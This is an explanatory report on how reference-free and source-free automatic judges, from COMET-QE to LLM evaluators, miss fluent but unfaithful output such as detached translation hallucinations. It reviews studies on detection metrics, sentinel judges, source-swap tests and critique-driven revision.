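# Why automatic judges miss serious unfaithfulness in fluent AI output

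## What a reference-free judge does and which errors count as severe

An automatic judge is a program that scores AI-written text or flags it as faulty, so that nobody has to read every output. Some judges compare the output with a reference, a correct version that a person has usually written in advance. In everyday use there is no reference. A reference-free judge usually works from the output and the source, the text the output must be faithful to. Much of what researchers know about how these judges fail comes from machine translation, where the source is a sentence in one language and the output is a sentence in another.

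Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched the output of a German–English translation system for severe failures. The system translated a German complaint that bus and subway tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm, as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." The English is faultless, but only the city's name comes from the German.

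### Fluency and faithfulness

Translation researchers have long rated fluency, which is how well formed the output is in its own language, separately from adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it carries over. For generated text in general, adequacy is more often called faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as staying consistent with the source and truthful to it, and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with the world. There may well be a hotel in the centre of Stockholm near the station, which would make the translation above true, but it is still completely unfaithful to its source.

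A reader who knows no German can check only whether that sentence is fluent. In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) call such translations misleading, and they counted 434 among 43,911 translated segments (0.99%) from a 2016 competition. They then showed 89 people in the United States a series of five translations, and after each one the participants saw a human translation. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another and misleading for a third. The clumsy translation badly damaged trust, while the misleading one did much less harm even though participants had just read the correct version. This was a pilot study with about 30 people in each group, but the danger is real. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested by mistake in 2017 because of an inaccurate Facebook translation.

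In a larger experiment, reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect decisions. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. In one message she wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The faulty English translation replaced "stepped on" with "write", and visitors had to choose between a photograph of a floor covered in characters and one of a wall of sticky notes. People with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often when the translation misled them, and their confidence did not fall measurably. People with good Spanish did as well as with correct translations, although there were only 36 of them. Visitors with no Spanish did not mark down even the clumsy translations, so not every reader uses fluency as a signal.

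### How a judge arrives at a score

Quality estimation (QE) means predicting a translation's quality from the source and the translation alone. One widely tested QE model is COMET-QE, which researchers at the translation company Unbabel derived from COMET, a judge that also uses a reference. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) describe the original design in *COMET*. It starts from a multilingual encoder, a neural network already trained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. The encoder turns each word or word fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the word in its context. COMET averages these vectors to get one each for the source, the translation and the reference.

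COMET then compares the translation's sentence vector *h* with the source's vector *s* by multiplying them element by element and taking the absolute difference |*h* − *s*|. It compares *h* with the reference's vector in the same way. A small network called the regression layer turns all these numbers into a single predicted score *ŷ*. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of (*y* − *ŷ*)², where *y* is the score human raters gave the same translation.

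In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) built a version of COMET that needs no reference by removing the reference from the input and shrinking the regression layer to fit. In the COMET paper, they note that the encoder aligns its vectors poorly across languages and that they expected the most important information to come from the reference. Without it, the judge depends on comparing a German vector with an English one.

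A judge trained to minimize squared error can still miss the worst translations if they are rare, even though squared error gives large mistakes extra weight. Suppose that 2 translations in 1,000 are hallucinations that deserve a score of 10, and that a judge gives both of them 80. Each has a squared error of 4,900, which together add 9.8 to the average across all 1,000. A second judge that is wrong by about 3 points on every translation has about the same average error. Training therefore doesn't favor the second judge, although only the second is useful for catching hallucinations.

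*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) presents a later QE model, built for a quality estimation competition, that joins the source and the translation into one input before encoding them. The encoder can then relate individual words in the translation to words in the source, whereas COMET compares only two finished averages. Some versions of the model also learn to label each translated word as OK or BAD. The sentence score still comes from a regression trained on squared error.

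Judging is easier with a reference. The oldest judges that use one, such as BLEU, count the word sequences that the output shares with it. The hotel sentence and the correct translation about tickets share a few single words ("the", "is", "in", "Stockholm") but no two consecutive words, so BLEU would score the hotel sentence near zero without any access to the German. But a good translation in different words also scores badly, so COMET and similar judges compare vectors instead.

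A third approach is to ask a general-purpose language model. Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, gave GPT-4 the source and the translation and asked for a score from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar), without training it on human scores. When they averaged the scores for each translation system, GPT-4 without a reference agreed with human raters on which of two systems was better in 87.6% of pairs, against 78.1% for COMET-QE. But about 60% of the individual scores were exactly 95. This hardly affects the ranking of systems, because averaging over many sentences evens it out, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether one particular sentence is safe to use. High agreement on rankings is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess individual sentences.

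### Kinds of error

Ji and colleagues illustrate unfaithful translation with a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." The outputs in the table are variations on their example.

| Error | Definition | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Content that has no connection with the source | The museum has a large garden. |
| Omission | Source content that is missing from the output | Michael went to the bookstore. |
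| Commission | Content added to the output or altered in it | Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend on Thursday. |
| Negation flip | A negative statement made positive, or the reverse | Michael didn't go to the bookstore on Thursday. |

These categories overlap. A hallucination is an extreme commission and usually also an omission, because the invented sentence replaces the real one. A negation flip is an omission when the system drops a "not" and a commission when it inserts one.

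Researchers also define hallucination differently. Ji and colleagues apply the term to any unfaithful output, including one that merely contradicts a detail of the source. Guerreiro and colleagues reserve it for output that is detached from the source, and treat a mistranslated name as an ordinary error because the system at least attempted to translate it. This report uses the narrower definition. A fully detached hallucination has no connection with the source. In their example, a sentence inviting guests to settle into their rooms, open the windows and breathe deeply became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The Stockholm sentence is only strongly detached, since the output kept the city. Outputs that get stuck repeating a phrase form another group. HalOmi, a later collection of human labels in eighteen translation directions, grades hallucinations and omissions separately.

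An error is critical because of its consequences, even if it affects only a few words. Rei and colleagues define a critical translation as one that departs strongly from the meaning of the source and could do harm where the stakes are high. Whether an error is critical therefore depends on the text as much as on the type of mistake. Wrongly reporting that Michael did not go to the bookstore probably harms nobody, but turning "do not take this medicine with alcohol" into "take this medicine with alcohol" could harm somebody, even though both errors only change whether the sentence is negated.

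### Two senses of severity

"Severe" can mean that much of the text is wrong, or that the consequences are bad. The hotel sentence is severe in the first sense because almost every word is wrong, but it would probably just puzzle the reader. The medicine label is severe in the second sense because, although it is missing only two words, the omission could put someone in hospital.

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025) rate the two senses separately in their dataset, *SynCED-EnDe 2025*. They translated English sentences from government guidance and online forums into German and had GPT-4o insert a single error into half of the translations: a wrong name or number, a flipped negation, an altered safety phrase or an insult. Each of the 1,000 test pairs has several ratings from 1 to 5. One rating covers the harm that could follow if nobody notices the error, from harmless to a critical inversion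 of meaning. Another covers how far the error spreads, from a single token to the structure of the whole sentence. A lost "not" can therefore score 5 for harm and 1 for spread. The overall risk score weights harm at 60% and departure from the source's meaning at 40%, and leaves out spread. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, so they are better evidence that the two senses can be separated than of how dangerous any given error is.

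The distinction matters for judges because the human scores used to train them reflect it inconsistently. The COMET team trained some models on HTER, the number of edits a person needs to make to correct the output, relative to its length. In a twenty-word sentence, a missing "not" takes one edit to fix, for a score of about 0.05, and so does a missing "very". A judge that reproduced HTER perfectly would rate either sentence as nearly flawless.

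Other models learned from error annotations under a scheme called MQM, in which trained annotators mark each error and grade its severity. In the version that Rei and colleagues used for COMET, a minor error counts as 1 point, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 10, and the total is divided by the length of the sentence. These weights reflect an error's consequences only up to a limit, since ten clumsy word choices count as much as one reversed instruction. The third kind of training score, direct assessment, is a human's overall rating, and each rater decides how to weigh a small change with large effects.

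### Measuring detection

A judge that scores outputs can serve as a detector if it flags every output that scores below a set threshold. Suppose 10 translations in a batch of 1,000 contain a serious error, and the judge flags 28 translations, including 8 of those 10.

- Recall is the share of the real errors that the judge flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the flagged outputs that really contain an error, here 8 of 28, or 29%.
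- The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound outputs that the judge flags anyway, here 20 of 990, or 2%.

All three change with the threshold. A stricter judge flags more outputs, which tends to raise both recall and the false-alarm rate. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty output scores worse than a randomly chosen sound one. An area of 0.9 means the judge orders 90 out of 100 such pairs correctly, while guessing would give 0.5.

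A detector can have high precision but poor recall. Guerreiro and colleagues tried a simple rule that flags translations in which phrases repeat too often. All 32 translations it flagged in their collection were repetitive hallucinations, so its precision was perfect. But the collection contained 86 hallucinations of that kind, so its recall was 37%.

Precision, unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, depends on how common errors are. If half the translations in the example above were faulty, and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would rise from 29% to about 98%. Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad outputs can therefore make a judge look far more reliable than it would be in use.

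Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) report results that fit this pattern in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*. They asked language models for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a translation contained a major error, and reported F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o scored 0.96 for the faulty translations in the balanced SynCED-EnDe set. With the same instruction, it scored 0.52 on a 2022 set in which only 5.5% of translations were faulty. The two sets also differ in their texts and labels, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Further training on about 170,000 labelled pairs, most of them from the same 2022 collection, raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.39 to 0.91, which shows that a low score on rare errors is not inevitable.

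## What judges miss when they do not use the source

Only the German source shows that the sentence about a hotel in Stockholm is a bad translation. A judge that makes little use of the source, or never receives it, relies mainly or entirely on the output, and in the most deceptive hallucinations the output looks perfectly good.

### Predicting quality from half the input

In *Are We Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) asked whether quality estimation (QE) models really compare a translation with its source.

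The researchers trained ordinary QE models to predict editing effort (HTER) from the source and the translation together, and trained other models on only one of the two texts. The source-only models could not detect translation errors because they had no access to the translation, and the translation-only models could not check whether the translation matched the source. Both kinds still predicted the human scores well on the datasets that QE researchers were using at the time.

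Translation systems tend to do worse on long or tangled sentences, so the source alone gives some idea of how many errors to expect. Bad translations are also often clumsy, which a judge can see without reading the source. Sun and colleagues concluded that quality estimation models may be picking up how complex the source is and how fluent the translation is, without effectively modelling adequacy (whether the translation preserves the source's meaning). The hotel sentence is fluent English from a plain German source, so it would do well on both complexity and fluency.

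They blamed much of this on the datasets. Most of the translations were good, so missing the few serious errors barely lowered a model's score. The datasets also contained statistical artifacts, which are surface features of the text that happened to correlate with HTER. If sentences with quotation marks needed more editing than others, for example, a model could do well by predicting a high HTER for any sentence that had them.

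These experiments show that a model could pass the tests used at the time without comparing source and translation, but not that a model given both texts fails to compare them.

Perrella and colleagues (2024) designed sentinel metrics, judges deliberately denied information they need, as a standing check on evaluation campaigns. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three, which score a translation from the translation alone, the source alone or the reference alone. All three were trained on human scores that earlier campaigns gathered between 2017 and 2022. A sentinel should rank near the bottom of any list of judges. If it ranks among the ordinary judges, the test is too easy, or something other than faithful translation is predicting the human scores.

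The 2025 campaign, WMT25, used two sentinels as baselines. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each judge agreed with human raters on whether one of two translations of the same text was better or both were equally good. The source-only sentinel scored 0.193. It has to give every translation of a text the same score, so it can be right only when the human scores tie too. The output-only sentinel scored 0.494, slightly higher than CometKiwi (0.484) and GPT-4.1 (0.489), which both read the source.

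Lavie and colleagues remark that the sentinels ranked low, as they should. But one of them still outranked CometKiwi, an established QE model, as it had in 2024. This does not prove that CometKiwi ignores the source, because the sentinel was trained on different and partly newer human scores. Fluency and adequacy also tend to rise and fall together in ordinary translations, so a judge of fluency gets many comparisons right. Some judges that read the source did better. MetricX-25-QE, a newer QE model, scored 0.524, and on the separate task of ranking whole translation systems, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 against the output-only sentinel's 0.572.

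### Giving a judge the wrong source

A more direct way to test whether a judge uses the source is to replace the source and see how the score changes. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, did this with judges that read a source, a translation and a reference. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 translation directions and, without changing the translations, scored each one three times: with its own source and reference, with the source of another sentence, and with the reference of another sentence.

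COMET gave the translations an average score of 0.882 when the source and reference both matched. The average fell to 0.840 with the wrong source and to 0.446 with the wrong reference, a drop about ten times as large. When a system hallucinates, a judge likewise sees a fluent translation with an unrelated source. COMET's score fell in 98% of the wrong-source examples, but by too little to separate a hallucination from a slightly awkward translation. The reference in this test still matched the translation, which it would not do for a real hallucination.

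Gain and colleagues distinguish source access, where a judge receives the source as input, from source grounding, where its judgment depends on the source. By their measure, newer judges are much better grounded. The score from XCOMET-XXL, a larger successor to COMET, fell from 0.846 to 0.438 with the wrong source and to 0.236 with the wrong reference. For Google's MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, the wrong reference had 1.34 times as much effect as the wrong source, and the two had about equal effects for translations out of English. The criticism that judges barely use the source therefore applies to the original COMET but mostly not to its successors.

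All three judges had a reference translation, which a QE model lacks. A QE model may use the source more because it has nothing else to compare the translation with, or it may judge by fluency, as the models in Sun's experiments could. The swap test does not show which of these happens.

### The same judge with and without the source

Language models often judge the output of systems that write summaries or answer questions, and the judge may see only the finished text. To measure the effect of withholding the source, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judge the same instructions with and without the source, then compared its verdicts with the labels supplied with seven public datasets.

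All three authors work at a company, Hosho. Before running their experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions, each with a numerical pass mark. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met their pass mark. They kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers have to trust them about what they wrote before they saw results. The predictions for the two main comparisons, on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, passed, but most of those for exact quantities they derived from theory did not.

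RAGTruth is a collection of answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators have marked the errors. Kumar and colleagues used 250 answers with errors and 50 without. They asked three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to quote whatever was wrong, and measured how well the quoted characters overlapped with the marked ones. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three, scored an F1 of 0.217 without the passages and 0.476 with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model that costs a tenth as much or less, scored 0.336 with the passages, which is higher than Opus 4.8 scored without them.

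LLM-AggreFact is a collection of single claims that people have labelled by whether a source document supports them. The judges were measured by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 1,100 claims, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the document raised scores by about 0.20, compared with about 0.02 from paying for a better judge.

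### Why a better judge does not make up for a missing source

One question in RAGTruth was how much people usually pay to put a second floor on their house. The system replied that it could not determine the cost from the three passages it had retrieved. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The reply is fluent and cautious, and a good system should decline to guess when its passages don't contain the answer. But one of the passages gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply and pointed to the price range.

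Suppose a judge sees only an AI's output, "the cost cannot be determined", and not the source. The output is correct if the source has no information about cost and wrong if the source gives a price. Because the output is identical in both cases, the judge gives the same verdict and must be wrong in one of them. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the output doesn't show which source it came from.

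Information theory states this in general form as the data-processing inequality. If a judge's verdict *V* depends on the source *W* only through the judge's input *X*, then

*I*(*W*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The verdict cannot carry more information about the source than the input did. For an output-only judge the input is the output, and a faithful output carries a good deal of information about its source. A fully detached hallucination carries almost none, and nothing in its wording need give that away.

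A judge that sees only the output is most likely to miss errors when they are rare. Imagine 1,000 replies that all say the cost cannot be determined, of which 20 are wrong because the source passages did give a price. The judge cannot tell those 20 from the other 980. If it flags every reply, it will be wrong 980 times, but if it passes every reply, it will be 98% accurate while missing every error. A judge trained for accuracy will therefore learn to accept fluent, plausible output.

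This has a limit, because a judge also has knowledge of the world. A judge that knows building guides usually quote a price per square foot might well suspect the reply about the second floor. Kumar and colleagues describe this knowledge as a second channel that is partial and unreliable. The judge can use it to infer what a source probably said, or what is true in general, so it is a better check on factuality than on faithfulness.

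In one experiment, a judge became less accurate when it could read the question as well as the answer. The experiment used HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a hallucinated one and supplies the background knowledge needed to tell them apart. Without that knowledge, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.790 when it read only the answers and 0.645 when it also read the questions. The share of correct answers it flagged rose from 20% to 54%. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and compare the given answer with it. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of instructions also differed in wording.

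The experiments also do not show how far a judge could get without the source. According to the paper, the nearly equal scores of three judges show a plateau over a narrow range but do not prove a ceiling. The researchers did not measure mutual information in the comparisons above. When they tried elsewhere to use such quantities to predict which individual items would benefit from the source, the predictions failed.

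Asking the judge to look for internal contradictions also can't replace checking the source, because an answer can be consistent with itself and still contradict a passage, as the reply about the second floor does. In a test on 400 RAGTruth answers, adding a detector for contradictory statements within an answer cut the share of marked errors found from 65% to 30%, though it also cut false alarms by about two-thirds.

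### Misses and false alarms

Output-only judges often flagged too much in these experiments. On RAGTruth answers with no errors, the three judges flagged between 73% and 80% of the text without the passages, and between 25% and 57% with them. The instructions named the kinds of error to look for, and a judge that is told to look for errors but cannot check for them seems inclined to flag text indiscriminately.

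It is hard to say how many errors a judge misses without the source. Kumar and colleagues counted in two ways across 562 marked errors. When a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint identified a marked error, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When any complaint that quoted the marked text counted, the judge found 95% without the source and 92% with it. The second method gives a judge credit for quoting nearly everything, whatever its reasons, so the first is probably closer to what a user cares about. But no person checked the small model's decisions, so the character-overlap scores and the LLM-AggreFact results, which don't need such a model, are better evidence.

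On FRANK, a collection of news summaries with a human label for each sentence, the source helped only by reducing false alarms. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with four combinations of texts. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article.

| What the judge read | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
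| Summary and reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Summary and article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Summary, article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge that read only the summary caught 93% of the faulty sentences, more than the judge that also had the article. But it also flagged four out of five sound sentences, so someone using it would still have to read almost every sentence. Reporting only its recall would make it look excellent despite these false alarms.

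### A reference summary beside the source

The table also shows that giving the judge a reference answer along with the source can make it less accurate. On FRANK, adding the reference summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and more than doubled the false alarms. Two further runs gave almost the same figures. This matters because many teams already have a correct answer for each test item and might reasonably give it to the judge as extra help.

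The likely reason is that people can summarise an article in many ways. A summary may include a detail that the reference leaves out, and a judge that relies on the reference will call that detail unsupported even though it is in the article. Gain and colleagues describe a similar problem in translation. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could belong to either man. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a judge may mark down a translation that keeps the ambiguity, even though that translation is closer to the source.

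When given both the article and the reference summary, the FRANK judge behaved much more like a judge given only the reference than like one given only the article, as COMET did in the swap test. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in a long article, but they did not test that explanation.

A reference answer seems to mislead a judge when it is one of many acceptable answers, but to help when it is the only one. On HaluEval questions with one correct answer each, a judge given the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, against 0.852 when given the background knowledge and 0.645 when given neither. Part of that advantage is trivial, because a correct answer more or less repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more of the hallucinated answers, 88% against 85%.

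### How much of the source a judge needs

Sources can be long, and providers charge for language models by the amount of text, so it matters whether a judge needs the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, so it kept 98% of its recall. But it raised 3.73 false alarms per error-free answer, up from 3.36, and the experiment therefore missed the target they had set.

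Recall makes this result look better than it is. When the judge had all the text except the selected sentences, it still found 87% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. Since the relevant passages were gone, it was probably treating every claim it could not find in the remaining text as an error. The selected sentences are valuable mainly because they let the judge recognise correct claims.

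Giving the judge a source that belongs to another answer has a similar effect. The wrong passages raised the share of errors found from 61% to 76%, but they also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, the judge found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms. Burying the right source among ten unrelated documents did little damage, as the judge still found 87% of the errors. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by only half a point.

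Choosing source sentences by their similarity to the output's claims works well for commissions, where there is a claim to check, but poorly for omissions. A fact that the output leaves out may not resemble anything the output says, so the selection could discard the sentence that would reveal the omission. Even judges that read a whole consultation transcript overlook facts missing from the clinical note.

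### Where the source did not help

Giving judges the source helped them find some kinds of error but made them worse at finding others. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. When the evidence lay entirely outside the output, the source raised the share of errors found by 21 points on average. When it lay entirely in the output, as with a grammatical mistake, the source lowered that share by 10 points. The source may also help less when it is long. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, which suggests that the judge had the evidence but could not find or use it.

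In translation, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer of the errors that professional translators had marked when it could read the source, by about 7 points for English into German and 11 points for English into Russian. The authors had predicted that the source would help a judge most with omissions, less with mistranslations and least with errors of fluency. They think the source drew the judge's attention towards meaning and away from errors in wording, but they tried only one family of judges on these texts. Gain and colleagues cite a related earlier finding by Huang and colleagues (2024) that the source was sometimes unhelpful or even counterproductive for language models judging translations.

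These results are consistent with the information argument, which is only that a judge needs the evidence, not that it will use the evidence well. The marked errors also included many ordinary ones. With the source, a judge may miss more of those but catch the rare hallucinations that only the source can expose, and an average over all errors would not show that improvement.

### Revising on the judge's advice

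A wrong verdict matters more when a system acts on it. Some systems automatically send the judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the output for revision. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised them given only the responses, and the two models then revised their own work.

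The responses met 84% of the constraints before revision and 70% afterwards. When the researchers told the models to revise without giving them criticism, the figure rose from 84% to 87%. With criticism from a judge that had read the instructions, it rose to 88%, so even an informed judge's criticism added very little.

The uninformed criticism did harm by leading the models to break constraints they had already met. They fixed 90 constraints and broke 331, whereas with no criticism they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the models broke the rest while making other changes. Further rounds made the responses worse. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then to 71% and 68%.

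This judge did not know what the models had been asked to do, which is a harsher test than most real systems would face. In a follow-up, the judge could read the user's request with the constraints removed, as if the constraints were in separate instructions it could not see. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

On other tasks, accuracy also fell when the model was simply asked to revise, so the judge's criticism may not have caused the drop. On HaluEval questions, correct answers fell from 77% to 73% after criticism from a judge that had read the question but not the background knowledge, and to 74% when the model was only told to revise. On arithmetic problems, correct solutions fell from 88% to 85% after criticism from a judge that had not seen the problem, and to 69% after a request to revise without criticism. A model revising a finished calculation has nothing new to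 consult, and it may change a correct answer simply because someone asked for a revision.

When the tests were repeated with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic, its advice without the source or the task again lowered the results on all three datasets. With that material, its advice improved all three. The gain on the HaluEval questions was almost 16 points, compared with about one from Gemini's informed advice.

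## The German–English study that found quality estimation blind to hallucinations

A quality estimation (QE) model receives the source text, so it has the evidence to reject a translation about a hotel when the source is about ticket prices. Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether COMET-QE, then the leading QE model, uses that evidence when a translation system hallucinates on ordinary text. They compared ten detectors on the same translations, and COMET-QE was among the worst at finding hallucinations. Several later papers build on this result, and some complicate it.

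### Provoked and natural hallucinations

Good translation systems rarely hallucinate, so earlier researchers mostly induced hallucinations by perturbing the input, adding noise to the training data, or giving systems text from an unfamiliar field.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, followed this practice to study what happens inside a system when it hallucinates. They altered 50,000 English sentences by deleting random letters, capitalising random words or adding a stray token at the front, then had a system translate them into Chinese. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it had almost nothing in common with the system's translation of the unaltered sentence, provided that the earlier translation was reasonable and the new one was not just a copy of the English. This produced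 2,200 hallucinations, including one in which a few missing letters turned a statement about Republicans abroad and their elections into a Chinese sentence about who may delete comments.

Provoked hallucinations are easy to collect, but a system that fails on misspelled input may fail differently on clean text. Labels from an automatic rule are also doubtful, because a detector's success then depends partly on how well it matches the rule. Some earlier researchers had counted a translation as a hallucination if it scored below 1% on chrF2, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found that this rule flagged only two of 1.3 million ordinary translations.

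### Searching 1.3 million translations

The researchers trained a small German–English system on two-thirds of a public collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for the search. They removed badly matched pairs from this last third, leaving about 1.3 million sentences of the same kind as the training text.

There were too many translations for people to read, so the researchers used the ten detectors to choose a sample. They took the 250 translations with the worst scores from each detector, plus a random 250 from its worst 5,000 or so (about 0.4% of the total). This gave 3,415 translations, which two professional translators labelled after passing a test and attending three hours of tutorials.

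The translators judged 2,048 of the translations correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073. The other 294 were hallucinations: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory, the paper's term for output that gets stuck repeating a phrase. On a shared sample of 400, the two translators agreed closely about full detachment and repetition, with kappa values of 0.89 and 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa was only 0.45 for strong detachment, so results for that group are less certain.

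This way of choosing translations leaves out any hallucination that all ten detectors missed, so recall here means the share of known hallucinations caught. It also keeps only those sound translations that at least one detector flagged. These are harder to tell apart from hallucinations than everyday sound translations are, so false-alarm rates measured on this collection are much higher than a user would see.

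### How the detectors work

The researchers flagged the translations with the lowest COMET-QE scores, again about 0.4% of the total. They used the same cut-off for every detector that gives a graded score.

Two of the detectors are simple yes-or-no rules from earlier work. One counts how often the most frequent four-word sequence occurs in each text, and flags the translation if its count is at least two higher than the source's. The other flags a translation that the system has given to several different source sentences. For example, this system produced "The staff were very friendly and helpful" both for the German about settling into rooms and opening windows and for a phrase about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming.

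Two more detectors use attention. As the system writes each output token, it distributes one unit of attention over the source tokens, which determines how much it draws on each of them. Researchers had suspected that a hallucinating system puts nearly all its attention on the marker that ends the source sentence, because that marker says almost nothing about the content. One detector measures the share of attention that goes to the marker. The other measures the share of source words that the system has more or less ignored:

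(1/*n*) Σ*ⱼ* **1**[*aⱼ* < 0.2],

where *n* is the number of source words, *aⱼ* is the total attention that word *j* receives over the whole translation, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A translation of ten tokens distributes ten units of attention. If 9 of 12 source words each receive less than 0.2 of a unit, the score is 0.75.

Another detector measures how stable the translation is. The researchers had the system translate the same sentence ten more times with random parts of its neural network switched off, a training technique called dropout. They then measured how similar the ten versions were to the original translation. If the versions differ widely, the system has no settled translation for that sentence.

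The simplest detector is sequence log-probability. A translation system gives a probability to each token it writes, based on the source and on the tokens it has already written. The detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities:

(1/*L*) Σ*ₖ* log *P*(*yₖ* | *y*₁, …, *yₖ*₋₁, *x*),

where *x* is the source and *y*₁ to *y_L* are the tokens of the translation. If a system gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the natural logarithms are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and their average is −0.34. For probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 the average is −1.24. Without the division by *L*, every long translation would look doubtful, since each extra token lowers the sum. The score costs nothing extra because the system computes the probabilities anyway.

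The remaining detectors were chrF2, COMET, and a neural network from earlier work that marks individual words as hallucinated. The first two need a reference translation, so they were included for comparison. The network's developers had trained it on translations in which they replaced a few words.

### What the detectors caught

Log-probability was the best reference-free detector, and it did about as well as COMET, which uses a reference. COMET-QE flagged fewer than half as many hallucinations as COMET. It missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, which other detectors found easily, and also did badly on strongly detached ones.

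On ordinary translation errors, however, COMET-QE was as good as COMET. It gave its lowest scores to these errors and higher scores to fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong, so a user who checked a sample of them might reasonably conclude that it works.

The researchers also tried COMET-QE as a second filter, discarding another detector's flags when the translation had a good QE score. Applying this filter to the flags from log-probability lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had caught, even though every hallucination is a bad translation and should score poorly.

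Some detectors built for hallucinations did no better. Almost every translation flagged for attention to the end marker was correct, which contradicts the earlier suspicion that such attention signals hallucination. The rule about repeated translations flagged 47, of which 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. The word-marking network flagged mostly correct translations, probably because its training data contained nearly correct sentences and nothing like a real hallucination. The share of ignored source words was a good signal, second only to log-probability, but most of the hallucinations it identified were ones log-probability had already caught.

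In these comparisons, a miss means that a translation was not among a detector's worst 0.4%, so COMET-QE might have caught more with a looser cut-off. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured detection on the same collection at every threshold and found that COMET-QE was poor at detecting fully detached hallucinations whatever the cut-off. For these hallucinations, the area under the ROC curve was 0.66 for COMET-QE and 0.94 for log-probability. When each detector had to catch 90% of them, COMET-QE's precision was 6%, compared with 31% for log-probability and 3% or 4% for picking translations at random.

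Log-probability's advantage is less clear when all three types of hallucination are combined. Its area under the curve was 0.83, against 0.70 for COMET-QE, but at 90% recall their precision was almost the same, at 13.9% for log-probability and 14.2% for COMET-QE. As the threshold loosens, log-probability catches detached hallucinations early and repetitive ones late, so a user who wants to catch nearly all of both needs a very loose threshold.

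### Where COMET-QE did well

COMET-QE was as good as COMET at finding oscillatory hallucinations. In one example, the translation system rendered a German definition of aporia as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." A reader can see the error without knowing German. COMET-QE thus caught the hallucinations that are visible in the English and missed those that can only be found by checking the source, as one would expect of a judge that relies mostly on fluency.

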